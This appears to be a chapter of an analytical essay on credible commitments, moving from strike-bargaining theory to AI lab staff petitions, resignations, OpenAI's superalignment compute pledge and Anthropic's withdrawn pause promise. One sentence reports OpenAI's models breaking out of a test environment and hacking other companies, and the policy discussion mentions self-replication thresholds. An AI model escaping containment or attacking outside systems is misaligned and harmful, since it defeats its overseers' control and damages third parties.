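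Some of this can happen without any bias. If an optimist gives a rival a 50% chance of being sincere, a sceptic gives it 5%, and both agree that a concession is five times as likely from a sincere rival, Bayes' rule takes the optimist to 83% and the sceptic to 21%. The optimist has moved 33 points and the sceptic 16, so they disagree more than before, even though they read the evidence in the same way. The sceptic is biased only if they treat the concession as weaker evidence just because it came from this rival.

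Governments usually assess their rivals by committee, which may make them slower to change their minds. In a large experiment that Kertzer describes, groups first rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and revised that rating less after receiving new information. The experiment tested judgments of resolve, not of good intentions, so it applies only loosely to the Bush team's review of Gorbachev.

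Hindsight makes all of these signals look easier to read than they were. In June 1961 the CIA's estimators wrote that they could not tell whether they had failed to find launch sites because there were few or because the Soviets had hidden them well, which was fair given the facts they had. Concluding from the lack of evidence that there was little to find would have been right about missiles but badly wrong about anthrax. Anyone who trusted Gorbachev in December 1988 was relying on him to stay in power as well as to be sincere, and he almost lost power in August 1991. These are also famous cases in which the truth came out, and historians know less about the bluffs that nobody exposed.

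In December 1988, Gorbachev announced how many tank divisions he would withdraw and from which countries, and set a deadline of two years. The incoming Bush administration did not have to decide immediately whether he was sincere, because Western governments could watch for the trains carrying the tanks east and revise their opinion as each division left.

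## Strikes in wage bargaining and walkout threats at AI labs

Western governments could count Soviet tanks as they left East Germany, but a union has no comparable way to find out what an employer can afford. The firm knows its orders and costs, and it has a reason to say it can't afford higher wages whether or not that is true.

Economists use this difference in knowledge to explain why strikes happen. Workers lose pay and the firm loses output during a strike, so both sides would gain by agreeing at once to the terms they will eventually reach. In 1932 John Hicks attributed most strikes to faulty negotiation. Later theorists argued that even careful negotiators can end up in a strike, because a firm can show that it cannot pay more by enduring one. The same reasoning helps in judging what AI lab staff do when they object to how their employers build AI, although in that case it is mostly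 the staff who need to prove something.

### What a strike tells a union

Suppose a firm and a union are dividing the surplus from a new contract. The surplus is 10 if business is good and 4 if it is bad. The two cases are equally likely, and only the firm knows which is true. A strike uses up a fifth of the contract period and so destroys a fifth of the surplus. After a strike, the union settles at a rate of 4, the most a firm can pay when business is bad.

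The union could ask for 4 at the start, which either firm would accept, or ask for more and see whether the firm refuses. A rich firm that refuses keeps 10 − 4 = 6 for the four-fifths of the contract left after the strike, which comes to 4.8. It will therefore accept any first demand up to 5.2, since paying 5.2 would also leave it 4.8. A poor firm cannot pay 5.2, so it sits through the strike and then pays 4 for the remaining time, which is worth 3.2 to the union.

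| | Union asks 4 at the start | Union asks 5.2 first |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich firm (surplus 10)** | Union gets 4, firm keeps 6 | Union gets 5.2, firm keeps 4.8 |
| **Poor firm (surplus 4)** | Union gets 4, firm keeps 0 | Strike; union gets 3.2, firm keeps 0 |
| **Union's average** | 4 | 4.2 |

The union does better on average by asking for 5.2, even though it knows this will cause a strike half the time. But the strikes reduce the average amount the two sides have to share from 7 to 6.6. They cannot avoid this loss by talking, because if the union took 4 from every firm that claimed to be poor, rich firms would make the claim too.

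Whether the union should gamble depends on how likely it thinks it is that the firm is rich. If it puts that chance at p, the high demand brings it 3.2 + 2p on average, which is more than 4 only when p is above 40%. If the union could inspect reliable accounts, it would not need to gamble.

The union would do better still, averaging 5, if it could commit to never accepting less than 10. But a firm that refused 10 would probably be poor, and the union would then gain by breaking its commitment and taking 4. A rich firm can foresee this, so it has little reason to believe the commitment.

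*Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) extends this reasoning to firms whose surplus can lie anywhere within a range. Firms with a surplus above a cut-off accept the union's first demand. The others delay before making their own offer, and firms with a smaller surplus delay longer. In the simplest version, a firm whose surplus is 3% below the cut-off waits for about 3% of the contract period, or roughly a month for the average contract of 2.7 years in the paper's data. The length of the delay indicates a firm's surplus because each day without an agreement costs a richer firm more profit than a poorer one.

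### What the strike records show

If the firms that hold out longest are the poorest, longer strikes should end in lower wages. *Strikes, Wages, and Private Information* (McConnell, 1989) found this pattern in a large sample of American contracts, where real wages were about 3% lower after a 100-day strike. But a year later, David Card found no decline in Canadian contracts, as Cramton and Tracy acknowledge.

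Even the effect McConnell found is small. The median strike in Cramton and Tracy's data lasted 27 days, which at McConnell's rate would lower wages by less than 1%. The uncertainty in most wage talks is probably a few percent, less than the gap between 4% and 10%.

Cramton and Tracy (1994) later argued that if a strike will become more costly as inventories or strike funds run out, wages decline more slowly at first and may even rise. This is plausible, but it weakens the test, because a theory that allows wages to fall, stay flat or rise is hard to refute with wage data.

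Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson suggested a different account in 1969. Union leaders often know what the firm can pay, while their members expect more. Leaders who recommend a low offer risk being accused of selling out, so they let the members strike until expectations come down. In this account, the strike still conveys information from the firm, but to the members rather than the negotiators. Wages would fall in either case, so McConnell's 3% is consistent with both accounts.

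Most labour disputes in the United States never become strikes. Cramton and Tracy examined 5,002 contract negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Strikes occurred in 10% of them and lockouts, in which the employer shuts the workers out, in 0.4%. Another 47% involved a holdout, in which workers kept working under the terms of the expired contract while talks continued. Workers in a holdout can still put pressure on the firm by doing exactly what the rules require and nothing more.

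In Cramton and Tracy's model, a holdout reveals the firm's position as fast as a strike does, although it costs both sides much less. This holds even if the strike is a hundred times more costly. A costlier dispute makes each day of waiting more expensive for the firm, but it also proportionally increases the wage cut the firm can win by waiting.

A union's choice between a strike and a holdout depends largely on its alternatives. Workers in a holdout earn the old wage, so a strike becomes more attractive when inflation has eroded that wage or when low unemployment lets strikers find temporary work easily. Earlier studies of American and Canadian contracts found more strikes in both situations. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*, a study of American talks in the 1980s, found that unions struck less when employers were more likely to replace strikers, and estimated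 that a ban on replacements would have led to 30% more strikes from 1982 to 1989.

The theory fits the broad figures better than the details. Cramton and Tracy assumed that a firm's surplus could be up to 7% above or below its average. Their model gave a dispute rate of 52% and an average length of 32 days, against 57% and 37 days in the data. But they chose the 7% to produce a good fit, and they did not present this as a test. The model also implies that at least half of all negotiations should lead to a dispute, but in utilities only 43% did. And it implies that any given dispute should become more likely to settle as it goes on, but after the first week, about 11% of the remaining disputes settled each week, however long they had lasted. To reproduce this, Cramton and Tracy had to divide firms into 26 groups with different amounts of uncertainty.

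Other models make different assumptions about who is informing whom. Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, compared three families of models with North American strike records. In attrition models, each side waits for the other to give up. In screening models, the uninformed side keeps lowering its demands until the other accepts, as the union does in the example above. In signalling models, the informed side shows its position by delaying. The three make different predictions about how often strikes begin, how long they last and what wage ends them, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

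Strike records do not show what a firm could have paid, but an experimenter can set the amount available. In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information* (Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher, 1991), pairs of players divided a sum of money whose size only one of them knew. In some versions of the game, but not others, even the best arrangement the players could reach, given that the informed player might lie, could include strikes. This difference explained much of the pattern of strikes, which supports the theory. But the players also varied widely in how much they cared about each other's earnings and how much risk they would accept. The theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's preferences, which these strangers could not have known.

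A vote to strike is much weaker evidence than a strike. Members often vote yes to give their negotiators leverage, and even those who would never walk out may do so. Cramton and Tracy counted strikes rather than votes, but if members had authorised strikes in at least half of the 5,002 negotiations, at most one in five of those votes would have led to a strike. A no vote or a narrow yes is more informative, since it shows that many members would not support even the threat.

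### The OpenAI staff threat of 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had warned in a letter that they might resign and follow him unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Altman was back by 22 November, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

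Microsoft's offer gave the board good reason to believe that its staff would leave, but it also made their threat weaker evidence to outsiders of how strongly they felt. Suppose an employee would lose 100 by leaving with no other job, but only 5 by leaving with a place waiting at Microsoft. Someone willing to lose only 10 to bring Altman back would never resign into unemployment, but might well move to Microsoft.

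The staff also had money at stake. The crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An employee who cared only about the shares had as much reason to sign the letter as one who admired Altman or believed in the company's mission. The letter was therefore weak evidence of any particular motive and almost no evidence of what the staff thought about AI risk.

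The 700 signers influenced one another, so their signatures were not separate pieces of evidence. Once most colleagues had signed, staying behind meant working for a nearly empty company, and a missing name was easy to notice. Each new signature made leaving more attractive to everyone else, so the threat could grow more credible without anyone feeling more strongly. Because the threat worked, nobody knows how many signers would really have left.

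### Leaving with something to lose

A resignation differs from a walkout threat because the person has already left. It costs them the pay and shares they leave behind, minus whatever the next job offers, so a researcher who moves to a rival lab for a higher salary has paid nothing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Under the exit terms at the time, he expected to lose shares he had already earned by refusing, worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back such shares, and he kept his. His refusal is still strong evidence of how much he wanted to be free to speak, because when he refused, he expected to lose the shares.

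In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Six of them withheld their names, The Hill reported. When such an agreement means that criticism could cost former employees most of their savings, their silence is not good evidence that they left content.

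Giving up shares can meet Spence's condition, because it may cost a sincere person less. A researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030 should put little value on shares that can't be sold until 2031. A colleague who expects the company to prosper gives up much more by leaving. But the cost is also low for someone who is already rich or thinks the shares are overpriced, so an observer still has to ask why the person left.

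### A petition in July and a resignation in September

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI which automates AI research might improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

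Many signatories had almost nothing to lose by signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An Anthropic employee who signed was therefore agreeing with the boss, and people could sign whether or not they would accept a real sacrifice to slow AI development.

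By that evening, 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory had signed, according to one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. The blogger thezvi, who reproduced the count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that the best-known employees signed at a much higher rate. Anthropic's staff may be more worried than Google's, or they may have found it easier to sign something their chief executive had signed. Many of those who did not sign had had only a day to see the statement, so the low percentages do not show that they disagreed.

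Signing the petition carried a risk for some people. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that evening, when 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous. Some may only have wanted privacy, but others probably feared trouble at work. Another 70 left public comments, and several went further than the petition did. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. A comment like this from a named OpenAI employee is better evidence of alarm than a signature alone.

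The petition's vague wording helped it collect names, but makes it hard to tell which danger each signer had in mind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, complained about the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while some signers meant machines replacing humanity. thezvi thought the petition was excellent but agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose".

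The total was still useful because it showed staff at rival companies how many of them publicly agreed that their work might advance faster than their ability to control it. Kokotajlo and thezvi both became more hopeful after the petition appeared, partly because it attracted so much support. That support is evidence about whether lab staff can coordinate, but it doesn't show how much any of them would give up.

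Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was among the signers. On 8 September he resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent three years doing research at the two companies. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic had endorsed the request he signed in July, but far fewer of the petition's signers would have quit and accused their employer of recklessness, as he did in September.

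How much money Coxon gave up by leaving is less clear. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he may have lost a lot, but Fortune gave no figure for any shares he lost or kept. Sceptics have long suspected that warnings about AI are partly meant to advertise its power. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and his departure makes that explanation less likely. It would be stronger evidence if he had kept no shares, because he could still profit from any he kept.

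*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger gave up less than Coxon, since he kept his job. But he was well placed to know whether Anthropic had a plan, and admitting that his own employer lacked one went against his interest.

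Neither man's sincerity proves that he was right about the danger. Someone who makes sacrifices to leave shows strong belief, but the belief can still be mistaken. That belief deserves extra weight when the person has seen evidence that outsiders have not, as Coxon presumably had.

Within about a week, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The resignation probably influenced the timing, but it is unlikely to explain the whole change, because Altman had already talked in July about the need to pace development, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies.

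### A pledge to walk out together

A worried researcher may reasonably stay at a lab with thousands of employees because one resignation barely slows it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge in which each researcher would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. It leaves both numbers open and provisionally lists the labs as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would check that the signers worked where they claimed. Until the pledge took effect, it would keep their names secret and publish only a count for each lab, without naming the lab.

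The condition protects researchers from acting alone, which was the danger for Lab A in the stag hunt. It also means that early signers risk little. If a researcher would lose 100 by walking out and thinks there is a 2% chance of reaching the threshold, signing carries an expected loss of 2. If the chance rises to 60%, the expected loss is 60. The proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, so those who never meant to walk out would probably withdraw as the count approached N. A count just short of N would therefore be much better evidence that the signers would walk out than the same count with a much higher N.

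Keeping signers' names secret removes one motive for signing insincerely, because signers earn no public credit. But outsiders would have to trust the website's operators, and according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify someone's work email address. Even very worried researchers may not sign if they fear that their employer will find out.

Requiring every lab to reach N lets the least willing lab block the walkout. On its first day, the July petition, a much smaller commitment than a walkout, had signatures from 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. With N set at 100, Meta would have fallen short. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Dropping the reluctant labs would make the threshold easier to reach, but a walkout would then give those labs an advantage. One reader of the proposal estimated that the labs he trusted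 least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would need xAI's staff to join.

Reaching the pledge's threshold would not guarantee a walkout. If 100 people at a lab have promised to leave, one of them can stay, keep the salary and still get most of the benefit of the others leaving. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, a mass departure would have left little worth staying for. The pledge mainly discourages signers from staying by publishing their names once it takes effect, so that anyone who backs out loses face with colleagues. This gives signers a reason to follow through, but perhaps not one strong enough to outweigh the loss of a job. Foreign researchers on H-1B work visas face a further risk because they would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed.

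In the least demanding version of the pledge, which resembles a holdout, researchers would keep coming to work but do only safety research. They might keep their pay and visas, and if a lab let them continue, that would be some evidence of its priorities. But the lab might dismiss them, because unlike the workers in Cramton and Tracy's data, they would have no expired union contract to set their terms during the dispute.

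A pledge with few signatures would be hard to interpret. The proposal suggests that it would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself, by showing that researchers are reluctant to act. But researchers who saw no danger wouldn't sign, and neither would those who feared losing their jobs. The proposal's first step, a confidential survey asking what would stop people from signing, could separate these groups better than the pledge.

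Staff may also be losing the power that makes a walkout matter. The same reader objected that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that labs still seem to need their researchers, but that this may not last. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In the 1980s, American unions struck less when employers could easily replace strikers. A walkout does less damage to a lab that can hand its researchers' work to AI, so a walkout that would have stopped a training run in 2023 might only delay one a few years later.

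## Promises made by one lab: OpenAI's compute and Anthropic's pause

Researchers who resign make a sacrifice immediately, but a company that makes a promise gives up nothing until it has to keep it, and the company is often the only judge of whether it has. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. That September, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing new models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Within three years OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the research, and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise.

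### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips. OpenAI also announced a new team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The company was relying mainly on this team but expected many others to contribute.

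This wording set an amount, a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and a deadline, July 2027. It didn't specify how quickly OpenAI would hand over the compute, how much the new team would get or how anyone would count it. Because the amount was fixed, it would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as that total grew. If the total tripled every year, the share would be less than 1% by mid-2026.

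The announcement was also a job advertisement, so OpenAI could benefit from the promise long before it had to deliver. A lab that never meant to deliver would have had the same reason to make the promise.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never received close to a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 compute. Managers reviewed the team's budget every quarter and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The sources had an interest in a bigger budget for safety research, but they also risked their jobs or shares by talking. Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned.

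Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That may not have broken the literal promise, because one of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then stopped coming to work, which left the team without its strongest advocate. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, OpenAI was already failing to keep its promise while Sutskever, one of its most powerful people, was there to defend it.

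Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved them into its broader research arm. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended a shift towards testing models under development. Such testing is a reasonable research strategy, but the promise was about the different problem of controlling much more powerful systems that did not yet exist.

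That July, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep the promise. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research instead. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it would continue to devote 20% to "safety-related research" over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Altman then said in a post reproduced by NDTV that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

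The original announcement supports OpenAI on one point, because it said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also described the new effort as separate from work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If ordinary product safety counts towards the 20%, the promise becomes far easier to keep. Neither reply included a figure for the compute OpenAI had used so far.

OpenAI therefore broke the promise as its own safety researchers understood it. As of December 2026, it could still either keep or break the literal promise, because seven months of the four-year period remain. Outsiders have no way to check which it does.

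### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was much more specific. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of an ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

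Each level required certain safeguards, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet them. In a footnote, it wrote that even if other companies' models already posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) repeated the commitment but made the testing rules more flexible. Anthropic also admitted some lapses, which are listed in its log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

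Anthropic loosened the policy twice in spring 2025, shortly before its stricter requirements first applied. In March, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

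Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a promise to pause training if a new model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place. But in a footnote, Anthropic now said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. The 2023 footnote had ruled this out.

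OpenAI had added a similar clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI uses the clause, it must stay more protective than the careless rival, so very weak safeguards would be enough if the rival had none. Anthropic set no such minimum, but it promised to press the US government to act.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that stopping alone would help nobody if the others went on. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* excerpts the interview. Amodei and Anthropic's board approved the change unanimously.

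| Policy | What the lab may do if a rival is careless | What it still promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Nothing extra | To pause or delay until its own safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower its safeguards, after confirming that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable ones | To announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
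| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lower its safeguards, if a rival has passed a threshold or soon will and poses a serious risk to the world | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continue without the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | To publish its reasoning, and to get approval from its board and an outside trust if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |

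Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pause with two kinds of publication. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

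Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait for a strong safety argument for as long as it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the model's risks are contained, it will delay until it can do the same. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation most people worry about. Both also depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack, and without that evidence it isn't bound to delay.

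Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The training pauses of summer 2026 came after it had dropped its promise to pause, so a lab can pause without a promise to do so. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 and still had its appendix on competitors.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

Kaplan's argument is partly right, but it needs a stronger assumption than it appears to. Suppose four equally advanced labs each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one does is about 18.5%. If one lab pauses and the other three carry on as before, the chance falls to 14.3%. This is a real reduction, though less than a quarter of what a pause by all four would achieve.

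A pause by one lab can fail to reduce risk only if it makes the other labs more dangerous. Customers and researchers might move to less careful companies, or the paused lab might lose its influence over safety research and regulation. In this example, the pause backfires if the risk at each of the other three labs rises above about 6.6%. Anthropic claimed an effect of this kind, writing that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but its policy doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The invented figures also assume that the labs are equally careful. A lab that thinks it is much safer than its rivals will see less benefit in pausing, and most labs probably think this.

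The race also increases how much a lab would lose by pausing. Suppose that breaking the promise would lose a lab 10 units of value in staff and trust. When it makes the promise, it expects to lose only 3 by pausing, so it intends to keep its word. Three years later, its models earn far more, a rival is two months behind, and it would lose 30 by pausing. The lab will now break the promise unless it values what the pause would achieve at more than 20. A lone pause also achieves less in a close race, so the benefit of pausing has probably fallen as the loss has risen.

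A promise to pause therefore becomes harder to keep as the need for it grows, because the more capable a model is, the more it needs safeguards and the more money a lab loses by holding it back. Public promises are supposed to bind a lab, but this one could do so only if the penalty for breaking it grew as fast as the reward.

This excuse applies less to OpenAI, because it had promised a fixed amount of compute, which became a smaller share of the company's total as the company grew. Chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024, and any chip the team used was unavailable for products, but OpenAI could have foreseen this when it chose the amount.

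### What it cost to break them

OpenAI's main loss was staff. Both leaders of the team left within days of each other, and Fortune (2024) named eight others who had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman. The compute promise was only one possible reason for the departures. Leike complained more broadly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the fight over Altman's dismissal had already divided the company.

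It is harder to identify any harm that the revision did to Anthropic. Jacob Coxon resigned more than six months later, and his complaint was about the race as a whole. Anthropic's staff may have objected less because the company explained the change openly, or because many of them agreed with it. Its reputation probably suffered, since it had presented itself as the most careful of the leading labs, but nobody can measure that loss from its accounts.

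There is no clear sign that either company lost customers or investors over its promise. Most customers were paying for a useful model and had no stake in how OpenAI divided its chips or whether Anthropic would one day stop training. Both companies were growing so fast that even a large loss would be hard to separate from everything else that affected their sales.

The law did little to enforce either promise. Neither was a contract with the public, and the senators' letter brought a reply but no penalty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they may change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore punishes a lab more for secretly breaking its rules than for openly weakening them. Anthropic also wrote in the February revision that it would handle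 duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

The people who most clearly penalized OpenAI were those who could see its budget. Customers and senators had to wait for these people to talk, which OpenAI's exit agreements at the time discouraged.

### Was the pause promise always cheap talk?

There is a good case that it was. Anthropic ran its own tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy whenever its board agreed. It loosened the rules twice in the months before they first became demanding, and dropped the promise before it ever required the company to stop training. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". Its reason was the behaviour of rivals, which it had considered in 2023 and refused to treat as an excuse.

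The timing adds to the suspicion, because Anthropic dropped the promise as its most expensive requirement was approaching. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Under the old policy, the next threshold after that would have required security strong enough to stop theft by states. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic turned this requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry.

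But Anthropic did put resources into keeping the promise. It expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5% to 10% of its employees, and it had to build filters that block dangerous requests and sometimes annoy legitimate customers. Some of this work served its own interests, because any company wants to stop thieves from copying its product. The filters are better evidence that the promise mattered, since a lab that cared only about sales would have less reason to build them. GovAI also found that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards in February. The promise seems to have held except where keeping it might have meant falling behind competitors.

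Anthropic's public withdrawal of the promise is some evidence of candour. A cynical lab could have left the words in place and kept deciding that no model had crossed the next threshold. Outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong, especially as Anthropic had already admitted that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Instead, Anthropic accepted bad headlines. The evidence is not very strong, though, because a quiet breach was also risky. Staff had formal channels for reporting violations, and one leaked complaint could have done more damage than the announcement did.

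The withdrawal is much stronger evidence about Anthropic's plans. A lab determined to stop even if its rivals went on would have had no reason to give up the promise, so Anthropic probably would not stop for long in a close race with careless competitors. Rivals learned this too, and in a stag hunt that gives them less reason to slow down. But Anthropic's new promise to match careful competitors gives rivals a reason to be careful that the old promise did not, provided the labs can check each other's safeguards.

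OpenAI made no such announcement. It never withdrew its promise, and after the team was gone it described the 20% more broadly. Anyone who relied only on its statements would have concluded in August 2024 that nothing had changed.

### Dates, totals and ways out

OpenAI could have made its promise checkable by stating the amount in chip-hours, guaranteeing the new team a quarter of it by July 2024 and letting an auditor publish the running total. Researchers thinking of joining would then have known what they were being offered. By the team's last month, its members could have cited the published total instead of arguing over refused requests. A lab may leave out such details only because it is in a hurry, but it is harder to excuse if it refuses to add them when senators ask.

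Comparing a promise with later descriptions of it also helps. In August 2024, Altman described OpenAI's July 2023 promise as being for "safety" rather than "superintelligence alignment", and he left out that it covered only compute already secured. Broadening the purpose made the promise easier to keep, but removing the limit on compute, taken literally, made it harder, which suggests that Altman was not choosing his words strategically.

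Anthropic specified exactly what would trigger a pause, but its rules for changing those terms were weak. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could propose a change, and the board could approve it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect, but the policy set no minimum notice period. A regulator relying on the pause as a backstop could have lost it overnight. With six months' notice, the regulator would have had time to write a rule.

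Some escape clauses are in documents the public never sees. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with a rival that came closer to safely building AI as capable as people, and to help that rival instead. Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, had made this clause his top demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. The charter's public wording stayed the same, but according to his notes, as Tech Brew describes them, he discovered while the deal was closing that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival.

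## Safety commitments that many labs signed together

A lab that makes a promise alone can later break it and blame its rivals, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause. That excuse should be weaker if the rivals sign too, because nobody falls behind as long as everyone keeps the promise. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading AI companies signed four joint texts on safety, none of which is a law or a contract.

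### What the companies signed

| Text | Signers | Notable absentees | Deadlines | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft; 16 by July 2024 | xAI; all Chinese labs | None | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20, including xAI and China's Zhipu | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Apple | A published safety framework by February 2025 | Nobody |
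| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI | Microsoft, Amazon | None at first; 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 added later | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its own board |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada; ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | The United States, China, Google, Meta | None | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |

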